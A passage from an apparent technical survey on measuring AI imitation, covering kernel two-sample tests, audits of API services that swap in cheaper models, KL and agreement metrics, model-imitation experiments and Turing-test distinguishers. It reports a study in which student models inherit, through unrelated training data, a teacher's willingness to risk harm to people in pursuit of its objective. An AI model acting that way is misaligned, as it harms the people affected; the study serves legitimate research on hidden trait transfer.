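Suppose both models have to name a colour. The target outputs "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the imitator outputs each colour half the time. The kernel k is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two answers by the target match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two by the imitator with probability 0.50, and one of each with probability 0.50. So MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. With this kernel, MMD² is always the sum of the squared differences between the two models' frequencies, here 0.2² + 0.2². *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same formula to a model's choices between software tools, where there are only a few options.

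To judge whether a value of MMD² is large, the experimenter mixes the answers from the two sources, repeatedly divides them at random into two new groups, and recalculates MMD² each time. If only 1% of these divisions give a value at least as high as the original, the p-value is about 0.01. Unlike the shuffles for a classifier, these divisions require no retraining.

The identity kernel stops working on long answers because two long answers are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. This kernel gives partial credit for partial matches, so it can detect a difference in a small sample.

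A kernel that counts matching positions can miss some differences completely. Suppose the target writes the two-token answers AA and BB equally often, and the imitator writes AB and BA equally often. Two answers match in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different models, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Yet anyone who knew the two patterns could name the source every time. The identity kernel would detect this difference given enough samples, because its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

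Gao and colleagues tried their test on open models and altered versions of them. Each test used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected compression or a watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. When they compared entirely different models, it detected every substitution except some between closely related Llama models, where the detection rate was about 75%.

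These samples were tiny compared with the 10,000 texts per version that Cai and colleagues used to train a classifier, which still failed to detect compressed models. A classifier has to find a habit that shows up on new prompts. The kernel test compares many answers to the same prompt, so it can detect that a compressed model picks a word slightly more often in one place, even if that preference doesn't recur across prompts. An imitator can therefore match the target's style well enough to defeat a classifier and still differ from the target on every prompt. But the kernel test isn't always more sensitive. When Cai and colleagues ran it on smaller compressed models, it detected the compression less than 20% of the time.

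According to *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), testing a classifier's accuracy is almost a special case of testing MMD, with a kernel built from the classifier's predictions. In practice, a kernel test suits an experimenter who can ask the same question many times, while a classifier suits one who has a large collection of different texts.

### Auditing which model a service runs

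Auditors of commercial services have used these tests more than anyone else. They must judge from the text alone whether a company is running the model it advertises or has secretly substituted a cheaper one. This closely resembles an imitation test in which the advertised model is the target and the substitute is the imitator, though the substitute usually isn't meant to imitate it.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their kernel test to 31 endpoints, each of which was one of Meta's Llama models as served by one of nine companies. They accepted both the full-precision model and a common lower-precision version as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One flagged endpoint was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

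A flag doesn't show why the text differs, though. Companies choose their own temperature, add hidden instructions or penalise repetition, all of which change the text even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues compared the most probable answers from several services offering Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with those from their own copies, and in 100 queries the answers never matched exactly. A test that compares a service with a single reference copy may treat such differences as fraud.

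*API-TAIL* shows that a test can miss a substitution when its threshold is set high enough to pass every honest configuration. The kernel test was one of the two methods that detected nothing when a service answered one request in ten with a cheaper model, because the substitution affected too few answers to exceed that threshold.

The researchers' own method works when the auditor has a copy of the advertised model. It scores each answer by how improbable it is under that model. Honest changes of settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a shared shift. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method caught a one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case it caught none, even with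 400 requests. The substitute in that case was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own service with its default settings.

An imitation test should compare the target with itself under every setting a reasonable user might choose. A difference between imitator and target should count against the imitator only if it is larger than the differences these settings produce in the target. Classifiers seem less sensitive to settings than kernel tests. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart answers that one model gave under different sampling methods, its accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

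The test result can depend on the choice of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues ran the kernel test on the 24 endpoints in their audit of unofficial services, it rejected 11 with competition mathematics problems as prompts and 16 with advanced science questions. They also set up six endpoints of their own, three that served the claimed model and three that substituted another. On these, the test raised false alarms in 4.7% of tests and missed 18.7% of the substitutions. They point out that passing doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

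If a service reports the probability of each token, an auditor can compare those probabilities with the real model's. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check because it can reveal even that a model has been compressed, although differences in hardware and software add some noise. But it measures how much the models differ rather than how much their text gives away, since a distinguisher in an imitation test isn't given the probabilities.

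### What the text contains and what judges notice

Zhao and colleagues measured how much information about the source the texts contained (the encoding) and how much of it judges used when reading the same texts (the readout). Their target was human writing, but the method also applies when the target is a model.

The texts were short written answers to questions about why characters in eight stories said or did something. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could tell the AI from the person by their mistakes. They paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 (119 pairs) and GPT-5 (120 pairs). Neither model was told to imitate a person.

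In all, 3,824 people judged the answers, 1,904 for GPT-4 and 1,920 for GPT-5. Each read one story and one pair of answers and made one forced choice, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. Every pair appeared in both orders and under both instructions, with four judges for each combination. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then judged the pairs containing their own generation's answers equally often. All judges explained their choice in writing.

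To measure the encoding, the researchers described each answer by 12 features, such as length, typos, punctuation, redundancy and emotional words. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, to pick out the human answer in each pair from the differences between the two. For both generations, its accuracy was clearly higher than the average over 1,000 shuffles of the labels. The other figures in the table are d′.

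| | Answers by GPT-4 | Answers by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People asked to find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People asked to find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The GPT model asked to find the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The GPT model asked to find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones than GPT-4's, and the classifier did about six percentage points worse on them. People's performance fell much more, though most of the evidence was still in the text. Their performance also depended on whether they were told to find the AI's answer in a pair or the human one. These are logically the same task, and the texts were identical, but people's d′ for GPT-5 was 0.77 under one instruction and 0.27 under the other.

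The d′ values understate how well GPT-5 did. The researchers say they calculated d′ separately for each pair and instruction, which leaves four judgments in each order. After the log-linear correction, four right out of four counts as a rate of 0.9, so a perfect judge would score only about 2.56. On that scale, 2.09 means GPT-5 was right roughly 91% of the time, almost as often as the classifier. A d′ of 0.77 means about 65%, and 0.27 means about 55%. GPT-5 used nearly all the evidence the classifier had found, while people used a small part of it.

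The weights suggest why people did worse. Zhao and colleagues trained a second logistic regression to predict each group's choices from the same 12 features, which showed what the judges had relied on. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and people rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than human ones, and the best clues were dense punctuation and a lack of typos, but people still gave weight to length. People who often used chatbots were better at finding the AI's answer and relied more on the clues that still worked.

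GPT-4's negative d′ is a different kind of failure. When asked for the human answer, it usually picked its own. It was responding to a real difference between the texts, since a judge that couldn't tell them apart would score about 0. It tended to choose the longer text under both instructions, which was right when it was asked for the AI's answer and wrong when it was asked for the human's. An experimenter who pooled the two tasks would get an average d′ of about −0.2 and might conclude that GPT-4 couldn't tell the texts apart. Testing both instructions, as Zhao and colleagues did, reveals when a judge follows the same preference regardless of the question.

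The judges' explanations didn't always match their choices. The researchers had GPT-4o record which features each judge mentioned and whether the judge called them signs of a person or an AI, and checked a tenth of its work by hand. They then compared these stated cues with the ones the judges had actually used, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect match). In the GPT-4 experiments, people scored about 0.63 and GPT-4 between 0.10 and 0.18. GPT-5 scored 0.30, less than the people who judged the same texts. It mostly named features it had used, but got the direction of some of them wrong. For example, it described greater detail and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but had treated both as signs of a person when choosing. A distinguisher's explanations are therefore a poor guide to what gave an imitation away, and it is better to use a regression on its verdicts.

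The 92.5% accuracy could understate or overstate how much the text gives away. The classifier used only 12 features, chosen from cues that judges had mentioned, so a classifier that read the full text might do better. But the researchers describe cross-validation only for choosing one setting of their models, and don't state that the reported accuracies come from pairs kept out of training. With 12 features and 120 pairs, testing on the training pairs could add a few points. The test with shuffled labels used the same procedure and would be inflated in the same way, so the finding that the text contains evidence of its source holds even if the exact percentage is wrong.

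The 92.5% figure also applies to pairs, which are easier to judge than single answers. A forced-choice accuracy of 92.5% corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.925, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.61. If that figure is correct, the best possible test of a single answer would be right at least 81% of the time.

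## Measuring the imitator without a distinguisher

A classifier can show that an imitator's text differs from the target's, but not which parts of the target's behaviour the imitator got right. To find that out, we can compare the two models' answers directly, without the classifier. The best method depends on whether we can see the models' probabilities or only their answers.

### With access to probabilities

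A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and anyone who runs an open model can read these numbers. As before, let P(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x and Q(x) the probability that the imitator does. The cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x).

It measures how improbable the target's answers are, on average, according to the imitator. Even a perfect imitator won't reach zero if the target's answers vary, because nobody can predict a random choice with certainty. The lowest possible value is the target's own entropy, H(P), which measures how much its answers vary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds this minimum:

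KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is zero only if the two models give every answer equally often.

Suppose the target is an older model that usually answers A to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. These probabilities are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 1.17 | 0 |
| Newer model, answering normally | 10% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 1.82 | 0.65 |
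| Newer model, less confident | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Good imitator | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.03 |

For the newer model answering normally, the sum is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.80 − 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.65.

Most of this comes from option A, which the target chooses often and the newer model rarely. Making the newer model less confident cuts the KL by more than half, even though its most probable answer is still B.

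A low KL limits how accurate any distinguisher can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.12 for the good imitator, so no test of a single answer to this question can be more than about 56% accurate. A high KL doesn't guarantee that detection is easy. If the target gives some answer one time in a thousand and the imitator never gives it, the KL is infinite, but a distinguisher would rarely see that answer.

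With whole texts instead of four options, the sum has infinitely many terms. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual solution, which is to sample texts from P and average ln[P(x)/Q(x)] over them. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot between samples, and it can be negative, which the true KL never is. In the example above, a single sample of answer B would give ln(0.3/0.8), or −0.98. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell propose calculating the exact KL for the next token at every position in the sampled texts and adding up the results. This estimate has the same average and never varies more than the usual one, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

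If the target is a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can still collect its answers and calculate their cross-entropy under an open imitator. The target's entropy remains unknown, so the experimenter can't tell how much of the cross-entropy comes from the imitator's errors. But the target's entropy is the same for every imitator, so the difference between two imitators' cross-entropies on the target's answers estimates the difference between their KL divergences.

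A KL value also needs a scale. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared many pairs of open models on the same 10,000 texts. They report typical values in bits per byte of text:

| Models compared | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random starting values | about 0.1 |
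| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

These figures can't be compared with a KL over answer options, which applies to a whole question. They also don't predict what a distinguisher will detect. Compression changed the models about as much as fine-tuning did, yet the classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained on text from compressed models did no better than chance. The two studies used different models, and the classifiers were given only text, not the probabilities that Kishino and colleagues compared.

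### Comparing answers one by one

Without the models' probabilities, an experimenter can ask both models each question many times and compare how often each answer appears, as Babu and colleagues did for their fidelity score. It takes fewer queries to ask each question once and count how often the two models' answers match.

Even a perfect imitator won't match the target every time. In the example above, two independent answers from the target agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 36%. An imitator that always answered A would match the target 50% of the time, more often than a second copy of the target would. An imitator can therefore raise its match rate by giving the target's most common answer, so repeating at least some questions is useful for checking whether its answers vary as the target's do.

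Models can also match without any imitation. Two models that are both 90% accurate will agree on most questions because they are usually right. Looking only at their mistakes removes this effect, but models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

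Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA. It normally uses the models' probabilities but also works with answers alone. Suppose the models have accuracies p and q on questions with k options. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on a share

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

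of the questions. If they actually agree on a share o, then

CAPA = (o − e)/(1 − e).

Two models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions have an e of 0.813, so agreement on 85% of questions gives a CAPA of only 0.20. Two models that are 50% accurate have an e of 0.333, so agreement on 60% gives 0.40. The second pair agrees less often but scores higher because CAPA, unlike KL, adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

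Open-ended answers need closer reading because two models can be wrong in different ways. A June 2026 LessWrong experiment on whether a stronger model can fake being a weaker one included factual questions without answer options. In 1,137 cases both the imitator and its target were wrong, but they gave the same wrong answer only 32% of the time, even counting near matches. Scoring every shared failure as a match would have roughly tripled the apparent success rate in these cases.

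### Imitating a predecessor's mistakes

The main part of that experiment used mathematics questions with four options. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer as various older models would, giving only a letter and no visible reasoning. The researcher also asked them every question under a normal prompt, and counted how often their answers matched the older model's on the questions it had got wrong.

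GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 105 of the questions incorrectly. Under the normal prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong answer on 24 of them. When prompted to consider which errors GPT-4o was likely to make, it chose the same wrong answer on 52. It gained 33 matches and lost 5. If the change in prompt had made no difference, the gains and losses should have been about equal.

The baseline varies considerably between pairs of models. Without instructions to imitate, GPT-5.4 matched about 23% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only 9% of those given by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

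Opus reacted differently to the prompt about likely errors. It usually predicted that the older model would solve the problem, and then gave the correct answer itself, so its imitation got worse. (Opus may also have been unwilling to give answers it knew were wrong.)

An imitator can also fail because it lacks the target's ability. When the researcher let the older models reason step by step, Claude Haiku 3's accuracy on these questions rose from 38% to 85%, and GPT-4o mini's from 42% to 94%. GPT-5.4 was right only 74% of the time without reasoning, so it couldn't reproduce all their correct answers, however much it knew about the two models.

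### Changing only the name

The rise from 24 matches to 52 appears to show that GPT-5.4 could predict which mistakes GPT-4o makes. To check this, the researcher kept the imitator, question and instructions the same and changed only the name of the older model. The analysis used questions that the two named models had answered differently, so a perfect imitator would have changed its answer every time.

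GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under both names on 197 of 211 such questions, and Opus did so on 202 of 209. By the researcher's count, GPT-5.4 switched to the newly named model's answer on 14 questions.

The prompt therefore seems to have made GPT-5.4 answer like a weaker model in general, rather than like GPT-4o in particular. Weaker models often choose the same plausible wrong answers. If GPT-5.4 made 55 extra mistakes on the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and 60% of them matched, as in Kim and colleagues' data, it would gain 33 matches without any information about GPT-4o's individual answers. Their questions were different, so this calculation is rough, but it shows that common mistakes could account for the whole effect.

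GPT-5.4 had information about how capable its predecessors were and could recite GPT-4o's scores on well-known benchmarks, but it imitated their ability only roughly. When it imitated Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3, the difference in accuracy between the two imitations only partly reflected the real difference between the models.

The name swap resembles an older control for distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student may agree more with its teacher after training because it has learned the teacher's habits, or because both now give the correct answer more often. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates these explanations by training a second student in the same way on an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher about equally often, the agreement comes from general improvement rather than from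 copying that teacher.

A commenter on the LessWrong experiment also objected that it should count the imitator's mistakes on the questions that the older model got right. A prompt that hints at frequent errors could make the imitator wrong more often on all the questions. GPT-5.4 gained 28 matches on the questions that GPT-4o got wrong. If the same prompt had made it miss 28 more of the questions that GPT-4o got right, its overall agreement with GPT-4o wouldn't have improved. As with a distinguisher's hits and false alarms, experimenters should report both counts, or an adjusted measure such as CAPA calculated over all the questions.

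### When the imitator only becomes less certain

KL can give a similar false impression of success. The researcher repeated the experiment with Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, imitating an older Qwen model, and compared the two models' probabilities for all the answer options.

| Qwen's instructions | KL | Same top answer as target | Matches with target's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 0.757 | 56.0% | 29.0% |
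| Consider the target's likely errors | 0.575 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Mirror the target | 0.704 | 54.4% | 29.0% |

The prompt about likely errors lowered the KL by about a quarter, but only by making Qwen less confident, like the newer model in the third row of the invented example. Qwen's top answers agreed with the target's no more often than before.

To test this explanation, the researcher flattened Qwen's normal probabilities, making every answer less certain without changing which was most likely, until the average confidence was the same as under the imitation prompt. This gave a KL of 0.576, practically the same as with the prompt, even though the flattening used no information about how the target answers particular questions. With the prompt, more than 90% of the fall in KL came from questions on which Qwen's top answer hadn't changed.

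Any KL comparison between an older and a newer model should include this check. Newer models are usually more confident, and KL rises sharply when they give little probability to the older model's mistakes. Only a reduction in KL beyond what flattening achieves is evidence that the imitator has learned which answers the target is more likely to give.

### Movement from the imitator's normal writing

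A model's choice among answer options doesn't show how it writes. For free text, an experimenter can measure resemblance with a classifier's scores. An August 2026 study posted on LessWrong did this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of which imitated the other two.

All three models first answered the same 1,000 requests normally. A classifier trained on these answers identified the right model for 82% of answers not used in training. Each model then answered the requests again under two prompts, both of which instructed it to answer as a target model would. One prompt named the target, and the other showed three of the target's answers without naming it.

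The researchers measured how much the classifier's score for the target rose from the imitator's normal answers to its imitations. It rose by 6.2 percentage points on average with the named prompt (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 9.3) and by 21.2 points with the three examples (9.5 to 33.0). The largest rise was 37.5 points, when Gemini saw examples from GPT-4o.

The starting point matters because a model's normal writing may already resemble the target's. Suppose the classifier's score for the target rises from 30% on one imitator's normal answers to 35% on its imitations, and from 5% to 25% for another imitator. The first has the higher final score, but the instruction to imitate raised it by only 5 points, compared with 20 for the second. We need the change to judge the instruction's effect and the final score to judge whether the imitation would pass. Here, the imitators' text still had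 much of their own style.

The target's score could also rise because the imitator has become less like itself, without becoming more like the target in particular. With three models, this would raise the third model's score as well, so experimenters should check that score too. To control for the effect of being told to imitate, the researchers also told models to answer as themselves. The classifier's score for the right model then fell by 3.3 points on average, a change small enough to be due to chance.

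Three examples moved the models much further than the name did, which suggests that they knew little about how the named models write or made little use of what they knew. In Babu and colleagues' experiments, though, examples of a target's choices didn't help models predict its other choices. Style may be easier than preferences to pick up from a few examples, since every answer contains plenty of evidence of style.

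The researchers then trained three student models on the imitations, after removing any mention of who had written them. The students' writing moved 10.6 points towards the imitated model. But when asked what model they were, the students named the imitated model's family only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the imitator's normal answers, a difference that could easily be chance. They still named the imitator's family 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers. For example, if Gemini wrote the training texts while imitating GPT-4o, a student could learn to write more like GPT-4o and still be more likely to call itself Gemini.

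DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception. After it was trained on texts that Gemini had written as Claude, its claims shifted noticeably from Gemini to Claude. The researchers don't know what information in the texts influences these claims, but it evidently isn't just the style that their classifier measures.

### Style and substance

Earlier work found that an imitator can learn a target's style without acquiring its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models, including Meta's LLaMA, on large collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

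The researchers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on several features of style. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first, to see how closely ChatGPT matched itself. The last column in the table shows the share of the gap between the untrained model and ChatGPT that training closed.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After broad imitation training | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
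|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Score on factual questions (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |

By these measures, the imitators matched ChatGPT's style almost as closely as ChatGPT itself did, but their factual knowledge was worse than before the training. In one example, an imitator's answer about machine learning had the same structure and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but all its claims about the subject were wrong. The crowd workers probably missed many such errors because they weren't experts.

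Imitation could improve accuracy on a narrower task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT across all subjects would need far more data or a more capable starting model.

Later work has shown that imitation training can pass on much more than style. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The six models averaged 90.0% accuracy on logic, arithmetic and similar problems, compared with 85.7% for corresponding models without this training and 97.2% for R1.

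But the students hadn't learned which problems are hard for R1. Hu and colleagues measured a model's effort on each problem by the length of its reasoning. The students' lengths had nearly the same overall distribution as R1's, so a KL calculated from that distribution was low. Problem by problem, however, the correlation with R1 was only 0.32, no better than the 0.39 of the models without the training. The students often wrote long reasoning for different problems than R1 did, which a comparison of the overall distributions alone would not have shown.

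Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that a student answers more like its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how well students perform and how often they agree with their teachers. A student can become more accurate by solving problems that its teacher gets wrong, but it then agrees with its teacher less often.

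A student can acquire tendencies that don't appear to be in its training texts. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one Qwen model. When a goal conflicted with human safety, one version was more willing to risk harm and the other was more careful to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to such conflicts, and the researchers trained students only on the correct answers.

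They tested the students on scenarios in which an AI system must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. A small Qwen student avoided the harmful option in 59% of the scenarios when its teacher was the careful version, and in 31% when it was the other one. For another student, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the difference was 23 percentage points.

Part of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens in the teachers' answers, at positions where the other teacher would have chosen a different token. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of training, the gap between the students shrank from 28 points to 20 for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce the gap. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, with almost no difference between the Granite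 students.

Comparing the students' accuracy wouldn't have revealed which teacher each had learned from. On science questions that weren't in the training data, the two Qwen students scored 56% and 58%, and the two Granite students both scored 64%.

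## Testing the distinguisher on differences of known size

A direct comparison of answers can show how far an imitation is from its target, but not whether a particular distinguisher would notice a difference of that size. The experimenter can find out by testing the distinguisher on differences of known size. Audiologists similarly use tones of known loudness so that they can interpret a patient's report of hearing nothing.

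### Building the scale

The first test uses a difference of zero. The experimenter takes two sets of answers from the target, labels one "imitation" and asks the distinguisher to pick the real one. It should be right half the time. With 200 pairs, a distinguisher that guesses will get between about 43% and 57% right in 95% of tests. A result outside that range suggests that something in the set-up reveals the labels, such as the two sets having come through different services.

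The test at the other end of the range uses a difference that any competent distinguisher should catch, such as a much smaller model answering normally. Ministral accepted nearly every candidate in the GTT, so it would fail this test, and there would be no reason to test it further.

For the steps in between, the most exact method is to replace a known share of the target's answers with another model's. Let P be the distribution of the target's answers to a question, R the distribution of the other model's answers, and s the share replaced. Each answer then comes from the mixture (1 − s)P + sR, and its total variation distance from P is

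s × TV(P, R).

Replacing 20% of the answers therefore gives exactly twice the distance per answer that replacing 10% does, even if nobody knows TV(P, R).

In a conversation, a program can send a random share of the distinguisher's messages to the other model, along with the conversation so far. The target then continues from replies it didn't write, so its own replies may also change a little. Replacing whole conversations would be simpler, but it wouldn't measure how well the distinguisher notices small differences. For any distinguisher, the rejection rate would rise linearly with the share replaced, from the rate for real copies to the rate for the other model.

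Changing the temperature also produces differences of graded size. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the target answers a question with "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%. At 0.8, the split becomes 74% to 26%, a distance of 0.04. At 0.5, it becomes 84% to 16%, a distance of 0.14. The experimenter can calculate these distances from the probabilities if the model is open, but knows only which differences are larger if it is commercial.

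A quantised copy or an earlier version of the target is closer to what an auditor would meet in practice, but the experimenter has to measure how much it differs. Some of these differences may be too small for anyone to find in a modest amount of text. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained couldn't tell compressed models from the originals, so failing on the same texts wouldn't mean that a distinguisher is particularly weak. Running a good classifier or kernel test on every step of the scale provides a useful comparison.

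### Reading a threshold from the curve

The numbers in this example are invented. Two distinguishers each see pairs of 20-answer transcripts. In each pair, one transcript comes entirely from the target, and in the other the experimenter has replaced some of the target's answers with a smaller model's. The distinguisher has to pick the unaltered transcript. Each percentage comes from 200 pairs.

| Answers replaced | Distinguisher A | Distinguisher B |
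|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 49% |
| 1 of 20 (5%) | 59% | 50.5% |
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 68% | 53% |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 82% | 58% |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 94% | 70% |
| All 20 (100%) | 98% | 95% |

Each column gives a rising curve when accuracy is plotted against the share of answers replaced. The threshold is commonly set at the share where accuracy reaches 75%, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. For A, 75% lies midway between the results for 10% and 20%, so the threshold is about 15%. For B, it is about 52%. Sampling error alone puts A's threshold anywhere from about 12% to 18%, so money would be better spent on more pairs near the threshold than at the ends of the range.

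If the experimenter had tested only complete replacement, A and B would have looked almost equally good. But if each scores 55% against some imitator, that score corresponds to replacing less than one answer in 20 on A's curve and nearly three in 20 on B's. The same score is therefore much better evidence of a close imitation when it comes from A.

This comparison assumes the distinguisher is about as sensitive to the imitator's errors as to the smaller model's answers, and that assumption may be wrong. A distinguisher might detect weak reasoning but miss odd word choices. Testing it on more than one kind of difference reduces this risk somewhat, as does choosing differences that resemble the imitator's errors.

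### ELIZA as an easy check

Most published tests have no such scale, though some include a single easy case. The best-known is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass a Standard Three-Party Turing Test*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. The target of the imitation in this test is a person. An interrogator chats with two witnesses at once on a split screen, one a person and one a program, and after five minutes has to say which is the person.

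*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the transcripts, reports that the 284 participants in the main data played eight rounds each and were randomly assigned to be interrogators or witnesses. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each played in two versions, one of them instructed to act as an introverted, nerdy student at home in internet culture. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* says the participants were students and paid online volunteers, nearly 500 in all including a separate replication with 15-minute conversations. It also gives the win rates in the second column, the shares of rounds in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. The d′ values are calculated from these rates with the forced-choice formula.

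| Program | Win rate | Interrogators right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |

A perfect imitator would win 50% of rounds. GPT-4.5's negative d′ means that the interrogators noticed a real difference between it and people but mistook that difference for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. GPT-4.5 passed as human more often than Llama, but Llama was harder to tell from a person, since its 56% win rate was not significantly different from 50%.

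Including ELIZA helps test whether interrogators who fail to catch GPT-4.5 are inattentive, or willing to see a human in anything that replies. They were right in 77% of rounds against ELIZA, which rules out the extreme versions of both explanations. It doesn't show that they were attentive throughout, because interrogators who noticed ELIZA in 54% of rounds and guessed in the other 46% would also score 77%. They also caught GPT-4o slightly more often than ELIZA.

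A more serious objection is that ELIZA differs from people in ways that a modern model doesn't. ELIZA picks out keywords and turns them into stock replies, and a judge can notice that and still be unable to spot a language model playing a student. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts from an earlier Turing test and judge whether the witness was a person. Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time. Yet GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9% of its transcripts and real people to be human in only 34.8% of theirs, which gives a d′ of about −0.94, far below chance.

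Hager and colleagues found the same gap in much stronger judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read pairs of transcripts from the three-party test and had to pick the one with the human witness. Both were right on every pair that included ELIZA. Opus was right 95.8% of the time when the AI witness had no persona and 59.0% when it had one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 93.4% and 57.6%.

The check can also reject a good judge. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was the most accurate judge overall at 89.4%, and a persona hardly affected its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time on pairs with ELIZA, because ELIZA's text isn't like anything it was built to detect. An experimenter who required every judge to catch ELIZA would have rejected GPTZero, even though a judge only needs to catch imitators like those in the test.

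Testing a distinguisher on two known differences of different sizes can reveal more than testing it on one. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked people whether the path of a gaze across a picture came from a person or a program. In some trials the path belonged to a different picture, and judges' accuracy was 50%. In others the path was a single random point repeated, and accuracy was 82%. The judges could detect the repeated point but not a path that didn't fit the picture, so their failure to detect a program's gaze is weak evidence that the program looks at pictures as people do.

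### Judges who only read the transcript

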